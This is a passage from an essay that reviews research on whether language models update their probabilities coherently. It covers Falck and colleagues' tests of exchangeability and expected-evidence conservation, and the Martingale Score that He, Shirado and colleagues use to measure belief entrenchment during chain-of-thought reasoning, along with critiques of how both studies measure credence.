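They illustrate it with a trial of a headache drug in 100 patients. Halfway through, the company asks a language model to invent the remaining 50 records, one at a time, and repeats this many times to estimate how the trial will end. The invented records contain no new information about the drug, so the model's prediction for patient 100, averaged over all the records it might invent first, should equal its prediction for patient 51.

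Falck and his colleagues used artificial data whose true source they knew:

- sequences of zeros and ones, in which the probability of a one was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers drawn from a bell curve
- short texts about patients, in which 70 percent of those with a symptom had a disease and 30 percent of those without it did

They tested language models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared the models' sequences with those of a simple Bayesian model. Most of the language models passed when given 50 zeros and ones and asked to generate 25 more, although GPT-4 failed in two of the three cases. Failures were more frequent when the models had to generate 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the medical texts.

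Long sequences are a harsh test, because a model with a one percent chance of going astray at each step has a 22 percent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 percent chance within 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers.

They also checked whether the models' certainty grew at the right rate as they saw more data. Four times as many examples should roughly halve the spread of a model's estimates. The spread shrank more slowly than this for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few examples.

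These results are good evidence that the models did not treat the data as a suitable Bayesian would, but weaker evidence that they violated the less demanding norms. The model's present probability for patient 100 is by definition the average of the probabilities it would give after inventing patients 51 to 99, so conservation of expected evidence holds automatically for any one patient. The test compares two different patients, and a coherent person who thought later patients were healthier would fail it. The models lacked exchangeability, the belief that the order of the records carries no information. The company knows that the order is irrelevant, so the models are poor tools for its purpose. But neither Jeffrey's theory nor logical induction requires everyone to regard every sequence as exchangeable.

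If a model reaches different conclusions when it receives the same records in a different order, it is not conditionalizing on those records, but the results of Jeffrey's rule can also depend on order.

The failure is more serious if the company asks about the same patient twice. Suppose the model gives patient 51 a 50 percent chance of recovery when asked immediately, but 60 percent on average when it first generates the other patients. The question is the same both times and the average is over the model's own predictions, so conservation fails. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination" because the model's prediction changes on average when the only new data are patients it generated itself.

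### Drift during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied what happens when a model reasons about a question in words. They wanted to detect what they call belief entrenchment, a tendency to move further in whatever direction one already leans. For each question they recorded the model's probability before and after a stretch of reasoning, and then fitted a straight line through all the questions:

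change in probability = *M* × (earlier probability) + constant.

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero if nobody can predict the change from the earlier probability. With a score of 0.10, a claim that starts at 0.80 will on average move 0.06 further upwards than a claim that starts at 0.20. For example, in a single step of reasoning, the first might rise by 0.03 and the second fall by 0.03. If the same tendency persisted for five steps, the first claim would drift from 0.80 to about 0.98.

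The questions came from three sources: the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, a Reddit forum called ChangeMyView where people invite others to argue against their opinions, and reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. He and his colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each model either no special instructions, instructions to think critically, or instructions to favour its first opinion. Across the three sources this made 54 combinations for chain of thought, and the score was positive in 51 of them. The averages were as follows:

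| Source of the questions | Average score | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | ±0.011 |
| Paper reviews | 0.086 | ±0.012 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | ±0.013 |

Instructions made little difference overall. The average score was 0.072 when the model was told to think critically and 0.082 when it was told to favour its first opinion, and the margins of error overlap. The results were less uniform when two copies of a model debated each other. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

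This kind of drift could also violate the weaker norms. No efficient trader could profit forever from such drift in a logical inductor. But a language model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of its earlier drift to learn from, so it may well keep drifting.

However, the Martingale Score is an average over questions, while conservation of expected evidence concerns what the reasoner itself expects. A positive score can even come from good reasoning. Suppose a model starts at 0.70 on claims of which 90 percent are true and at 0.30 on claims of which 10 percent are true, then moves to 0.90 and 0.10 after reasoning. Its Martingale Score is 1, ten times the average on ChangeMyView, because its initial forecasts were underconfident. But the reasoning improved those forecasts, lowering its Brier score from 0.13 to 0.09.

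Timid first guesses do not explain the forecasting results very well. He and colleagues found that combinations of model, instructions and method with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a Brier score slightly worse than 0.25. They say this demonstrates that entrenchment harms accuracy. But the evidence is a correlation, and although they controlled for the model, the instructions and the method, something else might have affected both scores. They acknowledge that they could not show the same link for paper reviews. ChangeMyView, where the drift was largest, had no correct answers to compare with, so timid first guesses remain a possible explanation.

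### Which number is the credence?

All of these tests assume that some number represents what the model believes, but they use different numbers, and a model could pass a test on one number and fail it on another. Falck and colleagues used how often a model generated each outcome. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated how confident it sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this method because they thought neither output frequencies nor a model's own statements of confidence were reliable enough. They call the result an expressed belief and leave open what the model believes internally.

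Random errors by the judge can't explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o overestimated the confidence of a first opinion, its next rating would probably be lower, which would push the score below zero. A consistent bias is harder to rule out. A page of argument may sound more confident than a single opening sentence, even if the model would bet at the same odds after both. Other judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.78 for three other language models, and of 0.88 and 0.72 for two people who each read about twenty problems. But if long arguments sound confident to everyone, the judges will agree even when they are wrong about how the model would bet.

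The models are also old by late-2026 standards. He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which have since become common. DeepSeek R1, the one clear example among their six, had the lowest average chain-of-thought score both in forecasting (about 0.026) and on ChangeMyView (about 0.051). This is some reason to expect less drift from such models, but the evidence comes from only one of them.

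The theorems about logical inductors don't help to interpret a finite record like this one. Vovk's test is better suited for this. To apply it, a researcher would need to elicit a probability from the model before and after it reasons, and treat both as prices at which the model would trade.

He and colleagues suggest that developers might train models to keep the Martingale Score low. This would be a poor target on its own, because a model that never changed its stated probability would score exactly zero. A model that raised or lowered its probability by the same amount depending on a fair coin toss would also score zero, apart from chance variation. He and colleagues propose checking whether the Brier score falls along with the Martingale Score, which would expose both kinds of model, but only on questions with known answers.
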